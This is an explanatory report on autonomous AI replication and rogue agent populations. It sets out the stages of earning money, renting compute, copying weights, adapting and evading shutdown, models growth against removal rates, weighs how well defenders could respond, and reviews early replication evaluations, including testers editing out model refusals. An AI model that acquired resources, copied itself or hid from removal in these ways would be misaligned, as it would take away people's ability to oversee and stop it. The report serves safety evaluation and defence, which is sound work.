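# Resource acquisition and self-improvement as a route to autonomous AI replication

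## What the pipeline is and which systems fit it

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up working copies of itself without human help. It is one step in the pipeline, a repeating sequence that concerns AI safety researchers. In this sequence, a model obtains money, accounts and computing power, runs copies of itself, keeps them running, improves itself, and then repeats the process, with no person in control.

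John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could reproduce itself. Researchers began testing language models for the abilities that self-replication requires in 2023, after developers had connected the models to tools such as web browsers and command lines. A model that could complete the whole pipeline would be hard to switch off, and nobody could confidently predict what many copies might do over several years.

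### What a running model needs

A language model stored on a disk does nothing until a machine runs it. The model consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training, and any machine that runs it must have them. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay about agents that copy themselves, uses 1 terabyte as a cautious estimate of a large commercial model's size, based on 500 billion weights at two bytes each.

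The weights have to fit into the memory of specialised processors. The field calls these processors, and time on them, compute. The self-copying experiment in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A 1-terabyte model would need at least thirteen of those for its weights alone. A model with 14 billion weights, the smallest that copied itself in the experiment, takes about 28 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on one.

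A model only produces text, so to act on the world it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools over many steps. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical one. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes which action to take, and the scaffold carries it out on a computer, adds the outcome to the text, and prompts the model for the next action. The model and scaffold together make an agent.

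A running model also needs electricity and a network connection, which usually come with a rented server that somebody has to pay for. Inside an AI company, the developer supplies all of this, and customers send text to the company's machines without holding the weights. For a model to run anywhere else, its weights must have got out through theft, a leak, or publication as an open-weight model that anyone can download. Without the developer's support, it then needs hardware, supporting software, a working scaffold and an income.

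The installation step alone requires getting software running as well as moving a file. Pan and colleagues counted a copy as successful only if the new machine was running two programs, one serving the model and one running the agent, and the agent answered a greeting. They also deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list, so the system had to identify what was missing.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the income condition as an inequality:

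$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The right side is its total costs over the same period: running the model, outside tools, rented servers and storage, payment fees, and work wasted on failed attempts. Failed attempts can be a large part of the total, because an agent that succeeds at one job in three has to pay for three attempts for each job that earns money.

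### The stages and how they form a loop

The pipeline has five stages, each of which the system must manage without a person:

1. Make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime.
2. Turn the money, or other resources, into compute.
3. Install copies of itself and maintain them.
4. Overcome obstacles and adapt to change, through research and self-improvement.
5. Avoid being shut down, by staying hidden or by withstanding attempts to remove it.

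Kinniment and colleagues at the evaluation group METR (then ARC Evals) described a four-part version of the pipeline, which they called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). In it, an AI system makes money, buys compute, installs and improves itself, and recognises when a strategy has failed and tries another. Their list has no separate entry for avoiding shutdown.

A hypothetical system in an unmonitored data centre illustrates the threshold. It has a computer to work on, internet access, a copy of its own weights and scaffold, and a modest sum of money. It meets the threshold if it can fund and create replicas that start with roughly what it had, and if those replicas have some chance against people trying to stop them.

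This setting is lenient because a laboratory cannot safely stage real autonomous replication. A system passes if it goes from one copy to a few, on the assumption that a few could become many. That assumption may not hold, because a thousand copies would compete for the same freelance jobs and leave far more traces than three. Passing would therefore justify alarm and closer study, but would not show that a large population could survive.

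The stages close into a loop because copies can earn. In Qu and colleagues' account an agent saves its surplus until it can afford a new server, then installs another agent there that earns and saves in turn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy clears $50 a week above its costs and that a new copy costs $500 to set up. Ten copies then pay for one more each week, so the population can grow by a tenth. Against this stands the removal rate, the share of running copies that defenders find and shut down in a given time. Qu and colleagues put the condition for survival as

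$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

where the left side is the rate at which new working copies appear and the right side the rate at which copies disappear. If defenders removed 15 per cent of the copies each week in the example, the population would shrink even though every copy made a profit. Earning more than the upkeep is necessary, then, and may be far from sufficient.

Adaptation keeps the loop going when websites close, banks tighten their identity checks, or competitors drive down the price of whatever the copies sell. Qu and colleagues describe an adaptation cycle in which the agent monitors its results, proposes a change to its strategy or tools, tests and deploys it, and goes back to the old version if results get worse. Self-improvement can also mean retraining the weights or building a successor, which requires far more compute and skill than rewriting instructions.

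They arrange these abilities into four levels of independence. At the first level, an agent depends on accounts and compute from a human sponsor, who can end it by withdrawing them. At the second, it covers its own costs but runs on a single host, so shutting down that host disables it however much money it has. At the third, it removes this weakness by replicating across hosts. At the fourth, it can also adapt reliably.

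A closed loop is worrying partly because of its potential scale. If the copies captured even a small fraction of the cybercrime or outsourcing business, they could command billions of dollars without the moral limits of a human workforce. Kinniment and colleagues add that copies could spend their resources on getting better at a specific task, such as designing biological weapons, and that crude harms like blackmail become serious when a very large number of copies carry them out. More broadly, they argue that a developer can estimate what one model might do in a test lasting a few hours, but has much less evidence about what a million copies might do over years.

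### Self-proliferation and its shifting definition

Google DeepMind calls roughly the same set of abilities self-proliferation. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) used the term for a model that could break out of its local environment, earn revenue, buy cloud computing with it, and operate a large number of other AI systems. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced tests for it. This report describes that paper from later works that review it or reuse its tasks. According to Pan and colleagues, it divided self-proliferation into maintaining a network of AI agents with internet access, acquiring resources, and self-improvement. The tasks included installing an open-weight model on a rented server and adapting a web-browsing scaffold to work with a local model. *Gemma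 2* (2024), a Google DeepMind report on a family of open-weight models, explains that there are ten challenges, each split into milestones, and that the scoring counts how much information an expert would have to supply for the model to finish. Gemini 1.0 Ultra completed none of the ten unaided.

Sources define the term differently. The *Gemma 2* report defines self-proliferation as starting goal-directed agents on other machines and acquiring the resources to keep them running, which leaves out self-improvement. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models choose to do, bases its categories on the behaviour of living things and lists seven capabilities, from self-understanding to survival and preserving a legacy. Definitions of self-replication are narrower still. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete working replica, including the weights, program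 code and software environment. Pan and colleagues also require the replica to be separate, so that it keeps running after the original stops. A headline that a model "can self-replicate" may therefore refer only to stage 3, on a machine that someone else supplied.

The definitions also differ on escape. Shevlane and colleagues include breaking out of the local environment, whereas Kinniment and colleagues deliberately leave it out of ARA because weights can leak or be stolen, so a model that could never break out of its developer's systems might still end up running somewhere else. Leaving escape out is more useful for the pipeline, since the weights of open-weight models are outside the developer's systems from the day of release.

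### Capability, propensity and adaptation

Most tests measure whether a system could run the pipeline (capability), not whether it would try (propensity). When the models in Kinniment and colleagues' trials refused a step, a human overseer edited the refusal so that the run could continue. In one long run this happened ten times, about 6 per cent of the agent's actions. The trials therefore measure what the agent could do without its refusals, which is relevant if a criminal has removed them, but they do not estimate how often an unaltered model would try to copy itself.

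A model's low propensity to start this process also offers less protection than it seems to, because a person could direct the model to do it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) allows for either a malicious person or the model itself starting the process.

Similarly, a system may be able to replicate but not adapt. It may install itself perfectly on a machine that its testers have prepared, then fail the first time a supplier changes its sign-up page. A reasonable standard for adaptation is that the system can handle the changes a normal year brings, such as a few websites shutting down, new checks against automated users, and a bug in the scaffold. Short experiments rarely test this, since little changes in two hours.

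### Four test cases

The table compares four systems, supposing in each case that the software works as its makers or users intend.

| System | Money | Compute | Copies | Adaptation | Avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer worm | Needs none | Takes it from infected machines | Yes | Only what its author wrote in | By spreading |
| Model that a criminal launches and leaves | Earns its own | Rents or takes its own | Yes, with weights | Yes | Yes |
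| Agent that copies its text files and rents a company's model | Earns its own | Rents servers and use of the model | Yes, without weights | Rewrites its files and tools | Weak while it depends on one company |
| Laboratory using AI to build its next model | Company pays | Company supplies it | Under company control | Yes, including new models | No, staff can stop it |

Replication by itself proves little. An ordinary worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer over a network, is small, carries no weights, and uses other people's machines without paying. It can still be hard to eliminate. *Personality Self-Replicators* recalls that agencies from eight countries acted together against the malicious program Emotet in 2021, seizing servers and making arrests, but it was spreading again within a year. A worm cannot work out a new approach when its author's methods stop working, and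 giving it money does not change that. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that buys its own servers and copies itself onto them after a person starts the first one. Its designers tested it on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. Each copy follows inherited economic settings, so the software covers the purchase and copying stages without a language model doing research or devising new strategies.

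The criminal's model can fit the definition in full. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms that people deploy from agents that replicate on their own initiative. The distinction matters for propensity and blame, but the stages are the same once the criminal has left the model to run on its own, which Qu and colleagues call "launch-and-detach". Whether the person has detached depends a good deal on who holds the money. The criminal can cut off the copies' funds if they all draw on one wallet he controls, but not if each copy keeps its own earnings. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the launcher to appear first, which suggests that early cases would fit the definition only partly, with a person still profiting and possibly still able to interfere.

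The agent that pays to use a company's model is the hardest of the four to classify. Agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, get their individual character from about 50 kilobytes of text containing instructions and memory. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that even a full megabyte of this text would upload in about a second on a slow home connection. A terabyte of model weights would take more than nine days on the same connection. Copying these agents is therefore trivial, and successive copies can alter their own files, so versions that spread well may eventually outnumber the rest. But every copy still runs by sending requests to a company's model. By Pan and colleagues' standard, a copy is not a separate replica, because it and the original both stop when the company cuts them off.

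The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent pay without human approval, but that operators can still shut down the model or the servers it relies on. People could also intervene through the hosting company or the payment services. Such an agent could therefore run the earning and copying stages but still be fragile at the last one. It would lose most of that fragility if it could switch to an open-weight model on hardware it rented itself, and if that model were good enough to keep the business running.

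A laboratory that uses AI to build its next model is outside the pipeline. This involves a great deal of self-improvement, but the AI is not independent, because the company pays, allocates the processors and decides what to train. The work may still produce models more able to run the pipeline. The boundary is rogue deployment, in which agents run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that agents doing AI research could set up an unauthorised deployment on the developer's own servers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of that risk for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Rogue agents on the developer's servers would start with weights and compute within reach and the developer paying the bills, so they could skip the money stage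 until someone noticed them.

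## The argument, premise by premise

The argument that the pipeline could end in catastrophe rests on six premises:

1. A model comes to run outside anyone's control.
2. It gains more than it costs to run.
3. It turns the surplus into working copies.
4. New copies appear faster than defenders remove old ones.
5. The copies improve enough to keep pace with the defenders.
6. A large population of this kind could do catastrophic harm.

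Premises 1 to 5 describe how a self-sustaining population could arise, and premise 6 explains why one would matter. METR published an analysis of this argument in November 2024, under the name "rogue replication". The later works used here cite it only for the outline of the threat, so this report leaves out its detailed steps, revenue and hardware estimates, and judgements about scale.

### The chance of the whole chain

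Suppose somebody gives each of the first five premises an even chance. Multiplying the five together gives

$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

or about 3 per cent, which sounds reassuring. But the multiplication is correct only if the premises are independent, meaning that learning that one of them holds leaves the odds of the others unchanged. The general rule is

$$P(1,2,3,4,5) = P(1)\,P(2\mid 1)\,P(3\mid 1,2)\,P(4\mid 1,2,3)\,P(5\mid 1,2,3,4)$$

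where the bar means "given that". A model that has built a profitable business with no help can very probably also rent a server and install software on it, so once premise 2 holds, premise 3 deserves much better odds than a coin toss. In the extreme case one underlying skill, perhaps the ability to carry a long project past unexpected obstacles, settles all five. A model with the skill then passes every step and a model without it fails early, so the chance of the whole chain is 50 per cent. In between, if the first step has an even chance and each later one has an 80 per cent chance given those before it, the result is about 20 per cent.

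The premises are probably less closely linked than in the extreme case. Premises 2 and 3 depend heavily on the model's skill, but premise 4 also depends on how quickly hosting companies and police act, and premise 1 may depend on whether a person decides to launch the model.

A chain of premises can also make an outcome look too likely. A reader who finds each of six premises 90 per cent convincing may think the conclusion is about 90 per cent likely, when it is 53 per cent likely if the premises are independent. Readers can also underestimate the likelihood by considering only one way a premise could be met. If a model could get out of control by three independent routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 66 per cent.

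Repeated attempts complicate the calculation further. Fifty independent attempts, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, would give about an 80 per cent chance of at least one success. But if success depends on a single skill and all fifty attempts use the same model, the later attempts add almost nothing to the chance of success. The odds would then depend on the arrival of a better model, which would change them for everyone at once.

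### Getting loose, earning and copying

Premise 1 is easy to meet for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can launch it and leave it running unattended. The premise is harder to meet for a company's unreleased model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which tested whether models could copy themselves onto other machines, notes that an agent acting on its own initiative faces barriers that a person launching a worm does not, because it has to get its own weights out and find processors to run them.

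Premise 1 is hard to undo because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 processors, while running it takes only a few. Training also leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and proving to another government that all of them have been deleted is, according to Barnett, an unsolved problem. Even if defenders stop every running copy, a file that can restart the process may therefore remain somewhere.

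At the scale of a population, premises 2 and 3 depend on how many copies a plausible stream of money could support. One reference point is business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals use company email accounts to trick staff into sending them money. *Small models, big threats* (2026) puts the losses from it at $2.9 billion in 2023. Suppose rogue copies took 1 per cent of that sum, $29 million a year, and spent it all on renting processors. At the rental prices in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a model of about 30 billion weights runs on one processor for $1 to $2 an hour, so the money would keep roughly 1,700 to 3,300 copies running all year. A 1-terabyte model running on thirteen processors, at $2.50 to $4 an hour each, would cost about $33 to $52 an hour, so the same money would support only 60 to 100 copies.

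These figures give only a rough sense of scale. Victims' losses are larger than criminals' profits, and a copy that runs on hijacked hardware has no rental costs. One installed copy can also serve several agents at once, so there could be considerably more agents than installations. A hundredth of the $2.9 billion lost to one well-known type of fraud could support thousands of small copies, but the full amount would support only about 6,000 to 10,000 large ones. Whether premise 2 holds depends on the income and costs of a single copy, which have to be estimated from tests of earning.

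Premise 3 also needs a definition of a copy. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count only active systems that can help add more systems, so a file of weights on a disk or a rented server with nothing running on it does not count. A controlling agent and its helper agents count as one if they act as one system. Their definition also covers more than replication, since a population can grow by recruiting AI systems that are already running elsewhere.

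### Growth against removal

Premise 4 is the one that most repays arithmetic. Suppose that the number of copies doubles every three days when nobody interferes. The continuous growth rate, which assumes that growth compounds at every moment, is

$$r = \frac{\ln 2}{3} \approx 0.231 \text{ per day}$$

or about 23 per cent a day. (Someone who counted the copies once a day would see a rise of 26 per cent, because copies made in the morning can make others by the evening.) If defenders remove copies at a continuous rate *m*, the population changes at the net rate *r* − *m*. The table starts from 1,000 copies.

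| Removal rate per day | Net growth per day | Behaviour | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +23.1% | Doubles every 3 days | 1,024,000 |
| 10% | +13.1% | Doubles every 5 days | 51,000 |
| 20% | +3.1% | Doubles every 22 days | 2,500 |
| 25% | −1.9% | Halves every 37 days | 570 |
| 40% | −16.9% | Halves every 4 days | 6 |

The removal rates in the third and fourth rows differ by only five percentage points, but the population slowly grows in one and slowly dies out in the other. So anyone confident that premise 4 is true, or that it is false, has to know both the replication and removal rates to within a few points, and nobody does. Researchers have measured replication rates on prepared machines, mostly with no one trying to stop the copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a partial exception, a test in which an automated process periodically shrinks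 the services an agent has deployed to take back resources, though this is a much milder obstacle than an investigator with a warrant.

Even successful removal can take a long time. At 25 per cent a day, defenders would need about a year to bring 1,000 copies down to one. They would have to keep up the effort throughout, while the copies presumably looked for ways round it.

Chance helps the defenders when the population is small. If all copies replicate at the same constant rate and face the same constant risk of removal, independently of one another, the chance that a line descended from a single copy eventually dies out is *m*/*r*. With removal at 20 per cent and growth at 23.1 per cent, this is 87 per cent, even though the population grows on average. The lines descended from ten copies all die out about 24 per cent of the time, and those from a hundred almost never do. Several early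 outbreaks could therefore fail by chance before one succeeded, so a record of failed outbreaks would be weak evidence that the next one will fail.

An average removal rate can also mislead when some copies are much harder to remove than others. Suppose 900 copies run on rented servers, where defenders remove 40 per cent a day, and 100 run on hardware that nobody tracks, where they remove 5 per cent. Suppose also that each copy reproduces on the same sort of machine. The average removal rate at the start is 36.5 per cent, well above the growth rate, and the total falls by more than a third in the first week. A defender who watched only the total would think the problem nearly solved. But the copies on untracked hardware keep multiplying, and by day 30 there are almost 23,000 of them, with about six copies left on rented servers.

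### When copies work together

The calculations so far treat each copy as working alone. Crawley and Tanaka began from the same kind of balance between additions and losses, then asked what changes if copies cooperate. For copies that work separately, their equation is

$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu)$$

Here *N* is the number of copies, *τ* is the average length of one attempt to add more, and *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A success adds *κ* new copies on average, and *μ* is the share of existing copies lost in the time an attempt takes. The population grows when *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ* and shrinks when *q* is smaller. This threshold does not depend on *N*, because doubling *N* doubles both the gains and the losses.

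With cooperation, all *N* copies make one joint attempt, and its chance of success, *p*(*N*), rises with their number. To get a formula for this, Crawley and Tanaka treated the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra level of depth multiplies the number of paths, so the work grows exponentially with depth, while each extra level solves only a constant share of the cases that had so far failed. If the work the group can do is also proportional to its size, the chance that the joint attempt fails is

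$$1 - p(N) = \left(\frac{N_{\text{ref}}}{N}\right)^{\beta}(1 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the success rate measured in a test with *N*<sub>ref</sub> copies, and *β* measures how much they gain from working together. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *μ*/*κ*, the break-even chance of success, gives a critical size:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}{1 - \mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

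A population shrinks below this size and grows above it, even though the individual copies are no more capable than before. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

In the worked example, a laboratory tests 16 copies, finds a 10 per cent success rate, and knows that the population needs 20 per cent to break even. With *β* at 0.035, cooperation cuts the remaining chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent each time the population doubles, yet the critical size is still only about 463. The laboratory would see its 16 copies dwindle and might reasonably call the model safe, but a group of 500 copies would grow.

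This threshold is very sensitive to the formula's inputs. If defenders raise losses by half, so that breaking even takes a 30 per cent success rate, the critical size rises from 463 to about 21,000. If instead the success rate of the 16 tested copies rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the critical size falls to about 90. In this model, a modest improvement in the AI can therefore undo the large gain in safety from a modest improvement in defence.

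Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and do not use it to predict real populations. Nobody has measured *p*(*N*) for the task of adding copies. Crawley and Tanaka cite tests in which success on software tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024, but those tasks did not involve adding copies. They also note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published tests of agent groups on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents.

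The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attempt adds copies in proportion to the current population. This is reasonable if the group finds a way into a very large pool of machines that every member can then use. If each success instead yields a fixed number of machines, say 50, the population would gain at most 50 copies per attempt, whatever its size. If it also lost a tenth of its members over the same period, it could never stay above 500. Cooperation would still help a small group survive, but it would not set off runaway growth. Which case is more realistic depends on how many weakly protected or unclaimed machines exist, and neither the formula nor a test of 16 agents can establish that.

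### Could defenders shut it down?

People who disagree about premise 4 often mean different things by shutting the population down. Some mean keeping it small enough to be a nuisance on the level of ordinary cybercrime, while others mean removing every copy permanently, which is far harder. Most objections to premise 4 are good reasons to expect the population to stay small, and most replies are reasons to doubt that it would disappear.

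**Large models are hard to move.** The processors needed to run a 1-terabyte model are expensive and in demand, and a security team can watch for a transfer of that size out of a developer's network. Once the weights are public, the transfer becomes easier, because a new copy can download them from any of several places and nothing needs to leave the original machine. Downloading a terabyte over a data-centre connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. Hardware is a more lasting obstacle, because a copy that needs thirteen processors can run in fewer places than one that needs a single processor, and is easier to notice in each of them.

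The population could use smaller models instead, but these are generally less capable, so they would probably earn less and make more mistakes. The fictional scenario *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* has about 100,000 rogue copies running by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027. In a discussion of the scenario, its author says that he initially expected larger effects, but that models of roughly human ability are too big for the population to exceed a few million. The scenario's numbers are invented, but the reasoning about size does not depend on them.

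**Large operations are easier to detect.** More copies mean more payments, accounts and identical behaviour to notice. An investigator who learns to recognise one copy may recognise thousands, since they share weights and much of their software. Crawley and Tanaka hold the loss rate constant in their main model but note that it could rise with the population for this reason.

A rising loss rate, however, puts a ceiling on the population. Suppose again that copies double every three days, and that removal starts at 5 per cent a day when there are few of them and rises by two percentage points for every thousand. The population then settles at about 9,000, where removal matches growth. To eliminate it, defenders would also have to find copies quickly when there are only a few, which is when they have the least evidence to work from.

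A population could hide better by splitting into small groups with no contact between them, so that the discovery of one would lead investigators to few of the others. But these groups could not pool their work, so they would lose the benefit of cooperation that lets a large population grow in Crawley and Tanaka's model. This trade-off is one of the better reasons to think that a rogue population of merely competent agents would be limited in size. There is little experience of actual detection, although Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered after the first one became public.

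**Defenders will have stronger AI.** The leading laboratories have far more compute than any rogue population is likely to get, and better models than the ones they release. They could use both to look for suspicious workloads, trace payments and repair the weaknesses that copies exploit. In the fictional timeline they do this, starting with the most harmful copies, many of which fail to hide their activity. Barnett observes that most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, so a rogue population shut out of those would have only the remaining chips to use.

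A better model does not give defenders the right to enter somebody else's building, though. A copy may be running on a smuggled chip that appears in no records, or in a country that declines to help, and Barnett warns that the absolute number of chips outside the big data centres is growing. As with the hidden 100 copies in the earlier example, defenders could be very good at clearing the machines they can reach and still lose because of copies on machines they can't reach.

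Defenders must also agree on what is happening before they act. *Infinite Potential*, an account of exercises by the American research institute RAND, describes one in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack before an international response could take shape. If copies doubled every three days, two weeks spent establishing the source would allow 1,000 copies to become about 25,000. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures, which would mean doing some of this work in advance.

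If ordinary measures failed, the remaining ones would be drastic. Barnett cites another RAND report, which explored setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disrupt electronics on the ground, and shutting down the global internet. Barnett doubts that even these would certainly work, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses. Either measure would also do enormous harm, which a government would hardly accept just to get rid of some copies running email scams. It might well tolerate the copies instead. Barnett, however, is discussing systems that are already catastrophically dangerous. For those, the same table classes the release of an autonomous model as almost impossible to reverse, whereas it classes many governance failures as reversible or only difficult to reverse.

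On the available evidence, a determined effort could probably keep a population of moderately capable agents small, at least while most powerful hardware is in large data centres whose owners cooperate. It probably couldn't remove every agent if the weights are public.

### Keeping pace

Some researchers reject premise 5. They expect rogue copies to be constantly evading removal, with a small fraction of the compute that laboratories have. To stay relevant, the copies would have to improve as fast as the laboratories' models, which seems infeasible for anything short of a vastly superhuman system.

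The objection is strong against the claim that a rogue population would overtake the laboratories, but Premise 5 requires only that copies be removed more slowly than new ones are added. Many of those removing them will be hosting companies and banks with ordinary tools and limited budgets. The copies could stay ahead of these companies even while falling further behind the best AI every month.

The copies also do not have to make every improvement themselves. In the fictional timeline, a rogue copy can improve itself only by fine-tuning its weights (training them a little further on chosen examples) and writing better scaffolds. The larger improvement comes when a much stronger model leaks in early 2027 and quickly replaces most of the existing population. Something similar could happen with each new open-weight release, which would keep the rogue population close behind the best public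 model. Defenders would have the new model too, so the release would not necessarily change the balance between them and the rogue copies, but copies that kept using the old model would probably not last.

Premise 5 would also become easier to meet if the laboratories slowed down. Governments might decide to restrict AI development, and rogue copies would not have to comply. Barnett adds that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by running, without a large training cluster. The restriction Barnett has in mind limits training, so it would be much less effective against such a model. Some who consider the argument overrated answer that a world able to agree on a serious slowdown could also agree to cut off rogue copies' supply of processors. That seems fair for the big data centres but less convincing for the chips that nobody is tracking, and a slowdown might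 last for years.

### From a large population to catastrophe

Premise 6 does not follow from the other five. Barnett, who is generally pessimistic about control, accepts that some systems capable of ARA might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm. For example, a hundred thousand copies writing mediocre marketing text would cause problems for hosting companies but would not be a catastrophe.

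The case for the premise depends on what the copies would do with their numbers. In the fictional timeline, 70 per cent of the copies in November 2026 are simply earning money, 20 per cent are conducting cyberwarfare for states, 7 per cent have miscellaneous aims and 3 per cent pursue destructive ones. With 100,000 copies, that makes 3,000 destructive agents, which would be a large criminal organisation by human standards. Yet most of their attacks fail, because they hack about as well as human professionals, and they are not skilled enough to help terrorists much with weapons of mass destruction. The first wave is not catastrophic even in a story written to imagine a world full of rogue AI.

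Selection might change the population of copies over time, as versions that spread well outnumber the rest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, warns that this could produce systems optimised for survival and spread rather than for human values, and that people might then be unable to restore control. The mechanism is sound, but it requires inherited differences between copies. Exact copies of one set of weights differ only in their instructions, memory and tools. Selection among those could favour more evasive habits fairly quickly, but would produce new abilities much more slowly. It would not necessarily favour destructive behaviour, since people are more likely to remove a copy that does conspicuous damage.

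The copies could also cause a catastrophe through their research. Barnett's category of catastrophically dangerous systems includes weaker ones that could substantially help to develop a dangerous successor. By that definition, a fairly small population could matter a good deal if its members were capable researchers with enough compute to test their ideas. Premise 6 therefore depends heavily on premise 5, which is another reason not to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

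Critics also compare rogue copies with other sources of AI risk. Companies and governments are deliberately deploying very large numbers of AI agents, some of them in sensitive work such as developing new AI. A model with harmful aims in one of those positions would start with money, hardware and trust that a fugitive copy has to struggle for. People with bad intentions can also misuse an open-weight model without leaving it to run by itself. The danger that the pipeline adds to these is largely persistence. Police can arrest a criminal and a company can switch off a server, but a population of copies that earns enough to cover its costs keeps running after the people who started it have stopped.

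## Tests of the separate stages, 2023 to 2025

Several premises of the argument depend on whether a model can earn money, rent a server, install a working copy of itself and keep it running, all without help. Since 2023 researchers have tested these abilities, mostly one at a time. A component test covers one stage of the pipeline, and the testers supply the other stages or leave them out. An end-to-end test requires the system to complete a whole sequence unaided.

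### Why evaluators split the pipeline

One reason for testing the stages separately is safety. In a realistic test of the whole pipeline, an agent would take money from real people, open accounts with real companies and install itself on machines without their owners' consent. If it succeeded, the testers would have caused the event they were trying to prevent. They can test a single stage inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with imitation banks and cloud providers.

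Component tests also give more information while models are weak. A model that can manage four of the five stages but always fails at the fifth scores zero on every end-to-end run, and so does a model that can't manage any stage, although the first may be one release away from success. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks with varied obstacles for a related reason. If all their tasks had depended on one skill, the scores would have jumped together as soon as that skill improved, with little warning. Their agents often failed to create accounts with web services, so for most tasks the testers provided an account to see what the agents could do after sign-up.

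The results are harder to interpret because testers need a theory of how the components fit together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set out such a theory in 2025 in *RepliBench*, a paper introducing a set of tests with the same name. AISI adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work back from a failure, such as a reactor losing its coolant, to the events that would have to come first. AISI worked back from autonomous replication to four broad abilities, and from those to individual tasks. It argues that models unable to do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but doesn't claim that doing them all would show that a model could.

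A failure is therefore more informative than a pass, provided that the task is really necessary. A model that can't get through a bank's identity check can't open a bank account, but it might pay in cryptocurrency or find a human accomplice, so the route is ruled out only if the model fails at every alternative.

A capable model can also fail because of a clumsy scaffold, a refusal or a small budget. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the usual caps on the compute an agent may use in a test changed both its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Strictly, a failed test is evidence only about that model with that scaffold and budget.

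A pass is weaker evidence because the tests leave out the transitions between stages. Testers start the agent with the right files in place and a valid account. In a real sequence, it would start each stage with any problems it had left in the previous one, and nobody would check its work in between.

### Four early agents and twelve tasks

In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues built four agents. Two used the public version of OpenAI's GPT-4, one in a very simple scaffold and the other in a scaffold that let it browse the web and delegate subtasks to new agents. The third used a pre-release version of GPT-4 in the second scaffold. The fourth used Anthropic's Claude with much the same tools.

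Each agent attempted twelve tasks, making 48 runs, and a person graded every run as complete, partially complete or not complete. The easier tasks included searching a computer's files for a password and finding a figure on Wikipedia. Other tasks were to create a Bitcoin wallet, make a phone call through an online service, and install an open-weight model on a rented server. The two hardest were to retrain an open-weight model to handle longer texts and to obtain a student's university login with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and the testers intercepted any emails and played the student's role.

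Kinniment and colleagues made all twelve tasks easier than ARA itself. They were fairly confident that an agent able to replicate and adapt in the real world would solve most or all of them, so widespread failure would be good evidence that an agent lacked this ability.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. On the harder ones, they often wrote plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but could not get past difficulties. In the email task, one agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name as the student, then built an unconvincing imitation of the login page. A security check stopped it from signing up with one web host, and it got stuck clicking the wrong element on another host's site. It had a reasonable idea of the task but kept building on its own mistakes.

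In another run, the agent had to keep itself in operation by making sure that its scaffold would restart within five minutes if it ever stopped. The agent guessed where the scaffold was stored without checking, and it guessed wrong. It then tested its work by giving a command to stop the program. The testers had put only a stand-in for the scaffold on that machine. If the real one had been there, the agent would have switched itself off, leaving a restart script that pointed to the wrong place.

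Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA. They had developed the scaffolds partly on tasks that overlapped with the test, which could have raised the agents' scores, but this hardly affects the conclusion because the agents still failed most of the harder tasks.

They did not extend the conclusion to the next generation of models, because better scaffolds, further training or larger models could each change the result. The public version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the pre-release version in the same scaffold, although OpenAI had intended the extra training to make the model helpful and harmless. A difference of three tasks is weak evidence when each agent tried each task once, but it suggests that an ordinary update can make a test result out of date even if nobody is trying to improve the abilities being tested.

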